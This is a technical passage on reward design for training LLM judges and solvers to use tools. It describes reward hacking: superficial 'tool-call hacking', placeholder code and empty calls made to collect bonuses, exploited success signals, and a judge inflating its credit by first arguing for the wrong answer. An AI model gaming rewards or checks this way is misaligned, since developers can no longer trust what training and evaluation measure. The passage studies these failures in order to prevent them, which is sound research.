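An estimate from a few rollouts is noisy. Suppose a tool raises a judge's accuracy on one pair from 60 to 75 percent, and the developer runs the judge eight times with the tool and eight times without. The table shows how often the tool would appear helpful, useless or harmful, and how often a tool that makes no difference would appear so.

| True accuracy without / with the tool | Appears helpful | Appears useless | Appears harmful |
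|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.75 | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 38.5% | 23% | 38.5% |

The useful tool therefore appears useless or harmful 35 percent of the time. If the estimate is zero, the tool term in AdaTooler-V's formula disappears and the judge learns from its verdicts alone. If the estimate is negative, the formula penalizes a call that the judge should make.

The penalty may be small. With an estimate of −0.125 and a limit of four calls, the penalty for the first call is about 0.014, far less than the 0.15 the call adds to the expected reward. But the penalty's size makes no difference in a GRPO group where every verdict is correct, so in such a group the wrong sign trains the judge to skip the check.

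Across many similar pairs, these errors partly cancel. Positive estimates for the useful tool outnumber negative ones by almost four to one, so a judge that learns general patterns should still learn to call the tool, though one that memorizes individual pairs would also learn the errors. Reducing the share of wrong estimates from 35 to 5 percent would take roughly 60 rollouts each way.

### Outdated estimates, extra rollouts and unidentified calls

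A model's need for tools changes as it learns. If a judge learns to count letters reliably in its reasoning, calling a tool to count them no longer helps. But with a fixed bonus of 0.5, the call still has an expected reward of 1.43, compared with 0.95 for answering without the call.

Mao and colleagues deliberately fixed their estimates before reinforcement learning. They criticize the tool reward in CodeDance, a visual solver, because it depends on the accuracy of the current rollouts. They argue that low accuracy may mean that a question needs a tool, or that the model can't answer it even with one. They also object that this measure shifts as the model changes. Their first point is sound, but it doesn't rule out repeating the paired measurement during training, much as *PRIOR* did for each checkpoint.

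Outdated difficulty estimates may have mattered little in *ToolVision*, because its 180 training steps amounted to less than one pass through the questions. EAPO avoids the problem by recalculating difficulty for every group. In *LightSearcher*, the recorded minimum never rises, so one lucky answer lowers it permanently.

Paired rollouts also increase the compute needed for training. The measurement in *ToolVision* took at least 518,000 rollouts for the questions that Mao and colleagues kept, while the reinforcement learning took about 184,000. Each measurement rollout took less compute on average, since none required weight updates and most used no tools. For AdaTooler-V, 16 runs on each of 300,000 questions come to 4.8 million runs of the larger model. Chen and colleagues avoid extra rollouts by including the two tool-free ones in the usual 16, and report that training converged about as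 fast as with other methods.

None of these methods identifies which call helped. On a question with w = 0.5, *ToolVision* gives the same bonus to a rollout with one decisive zoom as to one that also includes five irrelevant rotations. Mao and colleagues say that their counts measure a question's need for tools, not how a particular rollout used them. *LightSearcher* discourages extra searches on a question the model has answered with fewer, but it doesn't check whether the remaining searches were the useful ones.

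### What a version for judges would require

Lucky guesses make these methods harder to apply to judges. A solver rarely guesses the answer to an open question correctly, so success without tools is fairly good evidence that it didn't need tools. A judge choosing between only two answers can easily guess correctly, so its success without tools is much weaker evidence.

Under the thresholds in *ToolVision*, most pairs that require counting letters would get no bonus, because a judge with 60 percent accuracy would be right in at least 9 of 16 rollouts on about 72 percent of them. If the judge called the tool in half of the later rollouts, only about 7 percent of pairs would get the full weight of 0.5, even though calling the tool raises accuracy to 95 percent.

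EAPO could make the judge worse. Two forced guesses on the letter count include at least one correct verdict 84 percent of the time, which makes the call look unnecessary. If the other 14 rollouts each make one call, their expected reward is about 0.49, compared with 0.60 for guessing. The penalty in *LightSearcher* is milder. After one lucky guess, a call on the letter count would still have a higher expected reward than guessing, about 0.70 compared with 0.60, but a judge that is right 75 percent of the time without the tool would do better to guess.

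A version for judges would therefore have to compare success rates with and without tools, rather than take one success without a call as proof that the tool is unnecessary. The developer should measure these rates on the judge being trained and measure them again as it improves. Errors in the preference labels further increase the number of rollouts needed. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random, the measured gain in the example above shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, and detecting it with the same reliability takes about three times as many rollouts.

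Pooling similar pairs would reduce the work this takes. For instance, a developer could make one estimate of the value of code for all pairs with a length requirement and another for all requests for consolation. This would hide differences within each group, but the developer would be measuring which kinds of prompts need a tool instead of guessing.

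## Crediting each call by what it contributed

Adjusting the reward for each question still gives every tool call in a rollout the same credit. Training therefore penalizes useful calls when the rollout ends with a wrong result and rewards useless calls when it ends with a correct one.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, describe a solver that had to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. It sensibly searched for his father first and found the name, but then gave that name as its answer. Training on the outcome alone would make that search less likely, even though the mistake came after it.

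Process-level credit avoids this by rewarding individual calls. Developers can train a separate model to score calls, ask a language model whether each call was necessary, or measure how a call changes the model's own answer. All the experiments in this section trained solvers, so the calculations for judges are only illustrations.

### Why the errors don't simply cancel

Useful calls lead to correct answers more often than useless ones, so over many rollouts the misplaced credit should partly cancel. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how calls as a whole can still receive negative credit. It analyzes a variant of GRPO that counts a rollout's reward once for every turn, meaning each stretch of text the model writes between tool results. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the total credit on the tokens that make up tool calls is

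C = (M·σ / N) × (m₊ − m₋)

M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is m₊ in correct rollouts and m₋ in wrong ones. The total is negative whenever wrong rollouts average more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most rollouts are correct.

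Suppose a judge produces four rollouts on one pair. Three make a single call and reach the correct verdict, while the fourth makes three calls and reaches the wrong one. Each call takes 40 tokens, and each verdict takes one more turn. The correct rollouts average 20 tool-call tokens per turn, and the wrong one averages 30. The three calls in the correct rollouts each have an advantage of about +0.82, and the three in the wrong rollout each have about −1.22. Training discourages the calls on balance, although three of the four verdicts were correct.

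Averaging over tokens can make this worse, because long rollouts then count for more than short ones, and wrong rollouts are often longer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports that this weighting turned the total credit from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of batches in its experiments. Solvers also tend to call a tool again after an error. If the final answer is still wrong, the retry receives the same penalty as the failed call, even if the corrected program ran.

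The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter solver on mathematics problems with this variant of GRPO. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The share of calls that ran successfully also fell, but the solver kept using its tool about as often as before. Negative total credit doesn't necessarily make calls rarer, because the solver's alternatives at the same point may receive an equally negative advantage.

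The proposed remedy has three parts. It raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens for a question by the same amount, until their average is no longer negative. It compares the average reward of rollouts with and without calls, and uses the difference to adjust the credit given to the tokens that open a call or a direct answer. It also trains the solver to reproduce calls from earlier correct rollouts. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 28.6 to 33.2 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and from 42.6 to 46.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Removing any one part lowered the smaller solver's average by about 3 points.

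None of these parts identifies which call helped, and for a judge they could conflict. On pairs where the tool tends to mislead (case C), the average advantage of calls should be negative. The uniform increase removes that signal, so only the comparison between rollouts with and without calls still discourages the tool. Reproducing calls from correct rollouts also preserves the unnecessary ones.

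### Training a model to score calls

Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to score each call. To create examples, they had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer factual questions with a search engine. DeepSeek-R1 then read each complete rollout and gave every call two labels of 0 or 1. The necessity label was 1 if the call made real progress toward the answer, and the quality label was 1 if the query was clear and precise. The score is their product:

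s = s_necessity × s_quality

The same scheme works for code. DeepSeek-R1 marked a program as unnecessary because it multiplied 8, 0.25, 2 and 0.125, which is easy to do by hand.

They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the score from the rollout up to the call's result. Ten thousand labeled rollouts were enough for stable results. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on the same data did worse, and they suspect overfitting. They tested the scorer by having it choose among five rollouts for each question in HotpotQA, the set of multi-step factual questions. Its choices were correct 32.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.3 percent for a majority vote and 37.5 percent for always picking a correct rollout when there was one.

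During reinforcement learning, the last token of each call receives a reward of α·s, and the last token of the answer receives 1 if the answer is correct. Ma and colleagues tried this with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a rollout. A good critic should already give some process-level credit, because its prediction rises after a useful call, but predicting future reward accurately is difficult. With outcome-only rewards, their 3-billion-parameter search solver reached 32.8 percent accuracy with PPO and 42.3 percent with GRPO, although the two runs also used different learning rates.

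The PPO version resembles an ungated bonus filtered by a scorer. With α at 0.05, a useful call earns up to 0.05 and a useless one earns almost nothing, whether or not the final answer is correct. If the solver splits one search into two calls and the scorer rates both as useful, the solver earns the bonus twice.

GRPO required another change. Later calls tend to score lower because errors build up over a rollout. When Ma and colleagues compared all the calls in a group with one another, later calls therefore received negative credit, and the solver learned to make fewer calls. They solved this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls only with second calls, and so on:

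credit for call i = α × ( sᵢ − mean(sᵢ) ) / std(sᵢ)

The mean and standard deviation cover the i-th calls of all rollouts in the group. In one comparison, this raised accuracy from 41.2 to 42.5 percent. A separate count shows an increase from 2.36 to 2.72 calls per question. (The paper labels that count as a PPO result, probably by mistake, since PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group.)

Multiplying by α after normalization also keeps the credit small even if every answer in the group is correct, whereas GRPO can greatly magnify a per-call penalty in such a group.

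However, this credit contains little information about whether to make another call. The credits for all second calls in a group average zero, and rollouts that stopped after one call aren't part of that comparison. Even if every second call were needless, their credits would still average zero, so the solver learns to make better second calls but not to stop making them.

Adding the scores to the outcome reward improved average accuracy in all eight comparisons, which covered search and code, two model sizes for each, and both algorithms. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Scoring the calls made each training step about 9 percent slower. The ablation for the 3-billion-parameter search solver with PPO shows how much the labels matter:

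| Reward | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 32.8% | not given |
| Correct answer and quality label | 31.1% | 3.96 |
| Correct answer and necessity label | 32.3% | 2.82 |
| Correct answer and both labels | 34.9% | 2.75 |

Either label alone did slightly worse than rewarding only the answer. With the quality label alone, the solver searched almost four times per question, apparently close to the most its five turns allowed. That reward did not discourage well-written searches for things the solver already knew.

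Other forms of process-level credit also fell below the outcome-only result in this setting. AgentPRM, which labels a call by whether it can eventually lead to a correct answer, reached 31.9 percent. StepSearch, which rewards search queries for relevance and new information, reached 30.7 percent. The rival methods may have had less tuning, but rewarding individual calls doesn't guarantee an improvement. Raising the weight α from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 34.9 to 30.6 percent.

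### Penalizing only unnecessary calls

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, use a necessity label only to penalize:

R = Rc − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

Rc is again the reward for a correct answer. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, labels each call based on the question, the tool and the tool's input, without seeing the surrounding reasoning or the result. It labels a call necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without the tool. Necessary calls earn no extra reward, so the solver has no incentive to make calls it doesn't need.

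The penalty addresses the risk that a solver will learn to call a tool because of a superficial feature of the prompt instead of what the question requires. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one version, each factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then added the tag to new mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help.

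| Test and training reward | Searches, with tag | Searches, without tag | Accuracy, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer only | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K, with penalty | 0.2% | 0.2% | 92.8% |
| DeepMath, answer only | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% |
| DeepMath, with penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

The habit formed only when the solver had learned to use the tool well. Yang and colleagues tagged the mathematics problems in training to suggest Python, but the tags caused little unnecessary use of code on factual questions. The solver had made little progress on mathematics during training, so it may have had no successful use of code to connect with the tags. The association also had to be strong. With a different cue, the habit appeared when at least 80 percent of the training questions containing the cue called for search, and largely disappeared at 70 percent. A judge could learn a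 similar habit, such as searching whenever an answer contains a citation.

The experiment supports penalizing needless calls, but it isn't a strong test of the labels. Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics problems, where a fixed penalty for every search might have worked equally well. These results can't show whether the solver still made the searches it needed for factual questions. Each condition also had only one training run of 30 steps.

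With a penalty of 0.5, labeling errors could outweigh what a judge gains from a useful call. The letter count in case A raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.35. If the labeler wrongly marked the count as unnecessary in more than 70 percent of rollouts, the expected penalty would exceed this gain. For a call that raises accuracy from 80 to 95 percent, the threshold would be 30 percent.

### Comparing answers before and after a call

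In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a call's contribution without a separate scorer. They trained a solver that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. A typical rollout contains reasoning, code, more reasoning about the resulting image, and an answer.

During training, they ask the solver for its answer at two points. Just before the code runs, they add the marker that opens an answer and let the model complete it, which produces a₁. They do this again after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it, which produces a₂. A program gives each answer a score r of +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. The call's credit is

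Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁)

This credit includes the reasoning that follows the result as well as the result itself. A separate rule decides which parts of the rollout receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Δ | Text that receives the final-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +2 | The whole rollout |
| Correct | Wrong | −2 | The code and later reasoning |
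| Correct | Correct | 0 | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | The reasoning before the call |

A redundant call therefore gets no share of the reward for an answer the solver already had. A misleading call is penalized for spoiling correct reasoning, but a failed attempt on a hard question is not penalized.

Training combines this final-answer part, weighted 1, with a Δ part, weighted 0.15. Feng and colleagues normalize the two separately within each group. They switch off the Δ part for misleading calls because the final-answer part already penalizes those calls.

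This combination can still reward redundant calls. Suppose a group has four rollouts with one call each, three redundant and one misleading. The values of Δ are 0, 0, 0 and −2, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation about 0.87. Each redundant call then has a Δ advantage of +0.58, or about +0.09 after weighting, only because another call was worse. Rollouts without a call get nothing from the Δ part. On pairs like case C, this could encourage redundant calls while the final-answer part discourages harmful ones.

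On twelve image tests, the 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 68.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for the best similar solver. The solvers were trained on different data, so the ablation on five of the tests is more informative. The full method averaged 72.0 percent on those five. Spreading the final-answer advantage over the whole rollout lowered this to 70.0 percent. Replacing the difference Δ with the sum r(a₁) + r(a₂) lowered it to 67.5 percent.

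The sum failed because it rewards the solver for writing its answer early, since the answer is then available at both requests for it. Training accuracy initially rose fastest with the sum but ended below accuracy with ordinary GRPO. The difference doesn't reward early answers, because they raise both scores equally.

*TACO* treats shorter responses and faster answers as signs that the solver learned to call its tool only when needed. Responses fell from about 720 to 640 tokens during training. On V\*, a test of small image details, the solver took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 3.6 seconds for the competing model closest to it in accuracy. Both measures are indirect, and Peng and colleagues' timings showed that a solver that makes more calls can be faster. *TACO* gives multiple calls in a rollout one joint value of Δ, but almost all the rollouts in its experiments had only one call.

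### The same method on a judge

A judge that makes several calls would need a measurement after each one. Taking this measurement is fairly easy if the judge only has to choose between two answers. The developer can add the marker that opens the verdict and read the probability the judge assigns to each answer, without generating more text. The table shows invented probabilities for a judge that compares two letters.

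| Point in the rollout | Confidence in the correct verdict | Credit for the call |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 0.55 | |
| After counting the Os | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| After counting them again | 0.80 | 0 |
| After checking the capitals | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The three credits add up to 0.40, which is the final confidence minus the initial confidence. If k₀ is the initial confidence and k₁ to k₃ are the values after each call, the intermediate terms cancel:

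(k₁ − k₀) + (k₂ − k₁) + (k₃ − k₂) = k₃ − k₀

The judge therefore gains nothing by splitting a call. Suppose it counts the Os in letter A with one call and those in letter B with the next, and its confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and then to 0.80. The two calls receive 0.10 and 0.15, the same 0.25 in total. A flat bonus of 0.10 per call would give 0.30 for the original three calls and 0.40 after the split. It would also reward the original second count, which contributed nothing.

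The coarser measure in *TACO* would give no credit to any of these calls. At a confidence of 0.55, the judge's most likely verdict is already correct, so the measure counts every later verdict as unchanged. It doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. This matters less when Δ is averaged over many rollouts. If the judge's guess on the letter count is right in 60 percent of rollouts before the call and its verdict is right in 95 percent afterwards, Δ averages 0.70, twice the value of the call. But confidence gives the same information with less noise. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, a method for training search-using solvers, credits each turn by the increase in the model's probability of producing the correct answer.

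The credits still depend on the preference label. If the label is wrong, the letter count lowers the judge's confidence in the labeled answer from 0.45 to 0.20 and gets a credit of −0.25. The check of the capitals later lowers that confidence to 0.05 and gets −0.15.

### What the theory guarantees

*TACO* connects its credit to potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. They proved that this doesn't change which policies are best if the extra reward for each step has the form

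F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ discounts later rewards. The potential Φ assigns a number to each situation and must be zero once the episode has ended. If γ is 1 and Φ is the judge's confidence in the correct verdict, F is the credit from the previous table.

To meet the condition at the end, the step that delivers the verdict must subtract the final potential of 0.95. The total is then 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, which depends only on the initial confidence, not on the calls. *TACO* leaves out this subtraction, so its solver also gets some reward for ending with the right answer. That probably does little harm, because the outcome reward already encourages right answers, but the theorem no longer strictly applies.

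The guarantee also means that this kind of credit can't discourage needless calls. If the best policies don't change, a call that contributes nothing is still exactly as good as no call, as it is under an outcome-only reward. The credit can help the judge learn faster which calls are useful, but a developer who wants fewer needless calls still has to penalize them.

GRPO's normalization breaks another condition, which is that training must add the extra rewards unchanged so that they cancel. Suppose GRPO subtracts the group's average credit per call, m, from each of n calls. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the total becomes

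kₙ − k₀ − n·m

Each additional call now subtracts m from the total. If m is 0.10, the credits in the example become 0.15, −0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.10. Splitting the letter count into two calls would reduce the total to 0. If the average credit in the group is negative, each additional call adds to the total instead, so repeating a call is rewarded. The scores of Ma and colleagues never cancelled in this way, but subtracting a common average had a similar effect, since their solver learned to make fewer calls.

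A developer could avoid this by adding up the credits in each rollout before subtracting the group's average. The division would still change the size of the credit from one pair to the next. In a group where every verdict is correct, it could magnify a trivial difference in confidence. *TACO* presents the theorem as a reason to use a difference, and does not claim that the guarantee still holds under GRPO.

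### Objections

The credit may undervalue checks that usually confirm what the judge already believes. Suppose a judge is 95 percent confident in its verdicts and is right 95 percent of the time. On 19 of 20 pairs, a reliable check raises the judge's confidence in the correct verdict from 0.95 to 1, for a credit of 0.05. On the pair the judge got wrong, the check raises that confidence from 0.05 to 1, for a credit of 0.95. The average credit is about 0.10, half of it from the rare error, so the check still has some value.

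The objection is more serious for the coarser measure in *TACO*, which gives no credit on the 19 pairs where the judge was already right. The judge may see many pairs before a check earns any credit, and even a small penalty per call could train it to stop checking before then. The finer measure has the same problem when the judge is overconfident, because the judge's confidence can hardly rise.

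Necessity labels depend on what the labeler is told. Yang and colleagues told GPT-5 Nano that double-checking is unnecessary. Ma and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to allow a program that verifies a result the solver had derived by hand, but to mark a second program for the same calculation as redundant. Ma and colleagues' rule seems better for judges, since much of their tool use is double-checking. If a labeler always marked the letter-counting call as unnecessary, the 0.5 penalty would reduce the expected reward for making the call to 0.45, below the 0.60 for guessing.

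A second problem is that a call may get no credit for making a later call possible. Opening a document might leave the judge's confidence at 0.55, and searching the document might then raise it to 0.90. The search gets all 0.35 of the credit, although it couldn't have happened without the first call. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by also giving each call a discounted amount of the credit earned by the calls after it. Without the discount, opening the document would also earn 0.35.

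But sharing credit also rewards useless calls that come before useful ones. In the letter example, the repeated count would earn 0.15 from the later check of the capitals. Determining whether an earlier call helped requires comparing rollouts that include it with rollouts that skip it, which is the same comparison an outcome-only reward relies on.

A separate scorer also adds its own errors. In a sample of 100 rollouts, human annotators judged 89 percent of DeepSeek-R1's necessity labels and 89 percent of its quality labels accurate. The scorer trained on these labels will make further mistakes. Random errors mostly average out over a long training run, but consistent ones reinforce the wrong behavior. DeepSeek-R1 also read the whole rollout before labeling, so it may have marked down sensible searches that happened to find nothing. Using such a scorer for judges is also somewhat circular,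 because the developer would need a model that can already identify which checks matter.

Finally, a judge can inflate the credit for a call by lowering its confidence beforehand. It might argue for the wrong answer first, reducing its confidence in the correct verdict from 0.55 to 0.35. The letter count would then earn 0.45 instead of 0.25 for the same result. *TACO* proves that writing an answer early brings no benefit, but the proof covers only changes that affect both measurements equally, so it doesn't rule out this tactic.

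A developer could prevent this by measuring confidence before the judge writes anything and crediting its reasoning as well as its calls. The misleading argument would then receive a credit of -0.20, which cancels the extra 0.20 for the letter count. Training would have to count both amounts when it rewards the argument, because otherwise the call would keep its inflated credit.

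## How models collect tool rewards with superficial calls

A judge can collect most rewards for tool use by making a call, ignoring the result and giving the verdict it would have given anyway. This is easier than inflating its credit by arguing for the wrong answer first.

A tool call is superficial if the judge ignores its result. We can detect this by replacing the result with one that contradicts what the judge already believes and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose a judge already believes that letter A contains at least 40 Os, and its program returns 58. If the program returned a blank instead, the judge would probably keep its verdict even if it had read the result. If it returned 31, the verdict should change only if the judge relies on the tool.

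An unchanged answer is, on its own, weak evidence that a model didn't use a tool's result. In *ToolGate* (2026), most of a visual solver's tool calls did not change its immediate answer. But when the solver had been right and the tool returned something wrong, the solver switched to a wrong answer in roughly 14 percent of cases, so tool results did sometimes affect its answers.

Superficial calls also differ from needless ones. A judge can read a search result carefully and still gain nothing from it, which makes the call needless but not superficial. A judge that runs an empty program on the letter-count pair and then guesses has made a superficial call. It skipped a check it needed, even though the call still counts as tool use.

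*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the broader pattern "tool-call hacking", in which a model earns high rewards by formatting its calls properly and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. The paper limits the term to search and other retrieval tools because code failures are usually visible, but calls that run code can also be superficial.

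### What each kind of superficial call satisfies

| Superficial behavior | Reward term it satisfies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calling after settling on a verdict | Bonus for any call in a correct rollout | Observed in solvers |
| Repeating one cheap call | Bonus that grows with each call | Follows from the formula; solvers have overused one tool without such a bonus |
| Running code that does nothing | Bonus for writing or running code | Observed in solvers |
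| Choosing the expected tool with an empty query | Bonus for the right choice of tool | Follows from the formula |
| Citing results that played no part | Reward for valid citations | Follows from the formula; solvers have made false claims about results without such a reward |

*DeepEyesV2* (2025) provides the clearest case of empty code. It trained a solver to answer questions about images by writing programs. Without a bonus, the solver wrote buggy programs and then stopped writing code. With the gated bonus from DeepEyes, it began to write working programs, but later settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

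Models can also collect other rewards with superficial calls. *S1-VL* (2026) gives a full bonus for any call, a rule it introduced after an earlier reward had driven calls to zero. The bonus for OpenRM, Hu and colleagues' judge, would reward a Wikipedia search for one irrelevant word as much as a good search.

TIR-Judge is less vulnerable to superficial calls. A trivial program would meet the conditions that Xu and colleagues set for code, but a correct verdict without any call presumably earns just as much, so the model would gain no reward by adding one. The conditions could still favor simple, safe programs over informative ones that might crash.

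### Solvers that ignore what they zoom in on

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual solvers use the close-ups they request. The experiment replaced every close-up with a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. The table shows accuracy on V\*, the test of small image details.

| Solver | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
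| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes performed as well with the wrong crops as with the right ones. Mini-o3's accuracy dropped with the wrong crops. That drop overstates how much the model relies on the crops' content, because it often detected that a crop was wrong, requested more, and reached its call limit in 84.8 percent of rollouts. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly.

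They also probed the solver's answer before and after each call, much as *TACO* does, but measured the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option. For DeepEyes, a requested crop raised this difference by 0.41 on average, and a random crop raised it by 0.36. Merely making a call seems to increase the solver's confidence. If credit were based on the change in confidence after a call, about 87 percent of it would have gone to an effect that a random crop also produced. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, a random crop had almost no effect.

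Wang, Peng and colleagues classify 72.8 percent of DeepEyes's rollouts as "calling without looking", meaning that either the solver was almost certain before its first call or no crop noticeably moved it toward the correct answer. Across the solvers they examined, the reasoning before the call had already settled on the final answer in about 58 percent of such rollouts, compared with 28 percent of rollouts with effective calls. The category probably includes some genuine checks, because a solver that was almost certain might still have changed its answer if a crop had contradicted it, which a random crop rarely does.

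In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop made by the solver DeepEyes with one that didn't contain the target. Its output still described the target as visible 98.8 percent of the time. When they repeated the solver's training, this error rate rose from 51.7 to 100 percent over the training run, while accuracy without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent.

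CodeV, another solver, had the opposite problem. Its developers rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, but its output denied that the target was visible in 87.9 percent of the crops that contained it. Rewarding well-aimed calls evidently doesn't teach a model to interpret the results.

The cause is less certain. Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect outcome-only rewards, but they ran no training experiments, and DeepEyes had also received a bonus for its calls. Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that the solver can answer without zooming. They trained a new solver on questions where the correct close-up still helped, and added a reward for answering easy questions directly. This solver falsely claimed to see the target 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent without the question selection and added reward, and 96.3 percent without the initial fine-tuning on 1,000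 worked examples. Those examples, which included recovering from a zoom that missed the target, seem to have mattered far more than the choice of questions.

### Rewards for traceable evidence

Ma, Huang and colleagues studied solvers that answer factual questions by searching the web, reading web pages and querying a knowledge graph, a structured database of facts. They mainly compared these solvers with DeepResearcher+, which they trained with the same tools but rewarded only for correct formatting and answers.

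They looked for tool-call hacking in two ways. One was the entropy of tool use,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is tool i's share of the calls and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the model uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell as DeepResearcher+ trained. In a sample of rollouts after training, 94.6 percent of its calls were web searches and 3.2 percent opened a page. If a third tool accounted for the rest, H would be about 0.22. This shows a narrow habit, but a solver can search the web every time and still read what it finds.

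In the other test, which is closer to the definition, they replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and kept the structure. In their example, "DeepResearcher", which could mean DeepResearcher+ or its two-tool original, wrote that it had found the information and moved on. The solver trained with their method marked the response as unhelpful and decided to try another tool. They call this contrast consistent but give only one example and no rate.

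Their method, also called Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each call, the solver has to state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. Three rewards build on this:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if its tags are valid, the cited passages exist, and the solver cites something only when it says the result was helpful. Otherwise the step earns −1. The rollout receives the average, or 0 if it contains no calls.
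- **Sensitivity to evidence.** In one step per rollout, the developers alter the evidence and measure how the probability of saying "helpful" changes. If the solver had said yes, they replace the cited passages with unrelated text, and the probability should fall. If it had said no, they insert a plausible passage written by a language model, and the probability should rise.
- **Answer.** Early in training, this mostly rewards answers that the cited evidence supports, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. As the solver's accuracy improves, the weight shifts toward correct answers.

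The total reward is the average of the three. For example, if replacing the evidence with unrelated text lowers the probability of "helpful" from 0.9 to 0.2, the sensitivity reward is 0.7, which adds about 0.23 to the total.

Each part of the reward leaves room for superficial calls. A solver can make any call, label the result unhelpful and collect the full citation reward, while a direct answer gets none. On its own, the citation reward is therefore an ungated bonus of a third of a point for calling a tool. The sensitivity reward makes this harder to exploit, but it depends on whether the solver labels a passage "helpful", not on the final answer. A solver could learn to recognize and cite relevant passages and still answer from memory. The sensitivity reward also encourages accepting invented passages, which is a problem for a judge that has to catch false claims.

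The method worked well on the tests. The table gives unweighted averages over seven question sets. For the first column, a language model judged whether each answer was correct. F1 again measures overlap in wording.

| Solver | Judged correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original two tools | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher+, more tools | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use, fine-tuning only | 41.9 | 35.5 |
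| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4 | 57.2 |

Adding tools slightly hurt the solver trained with ordinary rewards. A deliberately irrelevant tool also hurt the Proof-of-Use solver less than it hurt DeepResearcher. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, adding this tool lowered the Proof-of-Use solver's score from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8.

These gains don't show how much superficial calling the rewards prevented, partly because the Proof-of-Use solver started from filtered examples written by GPT-5 and DeepResearcher+ apparently didn't. The ablations plot reward and accuracy during training. Altering the evidence in two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed early learning and ended lower, and removing the support score often made training collapse. None of these comparisons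 measures how often the answer changes when the evidence does.

### A success signal that a solver exploited

*VTOOL-R1* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained solvers to read charts and tables. A solver could edit the image once before answering, by highlighting, masking or outlining parts of it. A call counted as successful if its code ran without errors and returned a valid image, whether or not the edit was relevant.

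They first penalized failed calls, which drove tool use to zero. They then added a reward for successful calls that led to a correct answer. The solver learned to trigger the success signal with calls that contributed nothing to its reasoning, and stricter criteria for success didn't stop it. They give no figures for how often this happened.

The researchers saw no such exploitation when they rewarded only the correct answer. The 3-billion-parameter solver scored 64.0 percent on charts and 57.9 percent on tables, up from 51.8 and 41.3 percent for the same model untrained and without tools. The 32-billion-parameter solver scored 1.3 points lower on charts and 1.7 points lower on tables than its untrained version without tools.

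Wu and colleagues conclude that the outcome-only reward is the most reliable, which makes sense because an empty call earns no reward under it. But they didn't replace the edited images to check whether the solver used them. Their training also acted directly only on the final response, so the reward influenced the text that requested an edit indirectly. DeepResearcher+, which received no bonus for calls, still developed a narrow habit. Removing the bonus takes away one reason to make superficial calls, but it may not eliminate them.

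### Why judges are easier to tempt

No published report appears to describe a trained judge making superficial calls to collect a reward. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because detecting such calls requires replacing tool results, and the main experiments on trained judges measured accuracy and sometimes the number of calls. Based on the arithmetic, judges appear to be more at risk than solvers.

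A model can collect a tool bonus that is given only for correct answers by making an empty call and then guessing. If the bonus is 0.5 and the model guesses correctly with probability g, the empty call raises its expected reward by 0.5 × g.

| Task | Chance of guessing correctly | Guess, no call | Guess after an empty call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
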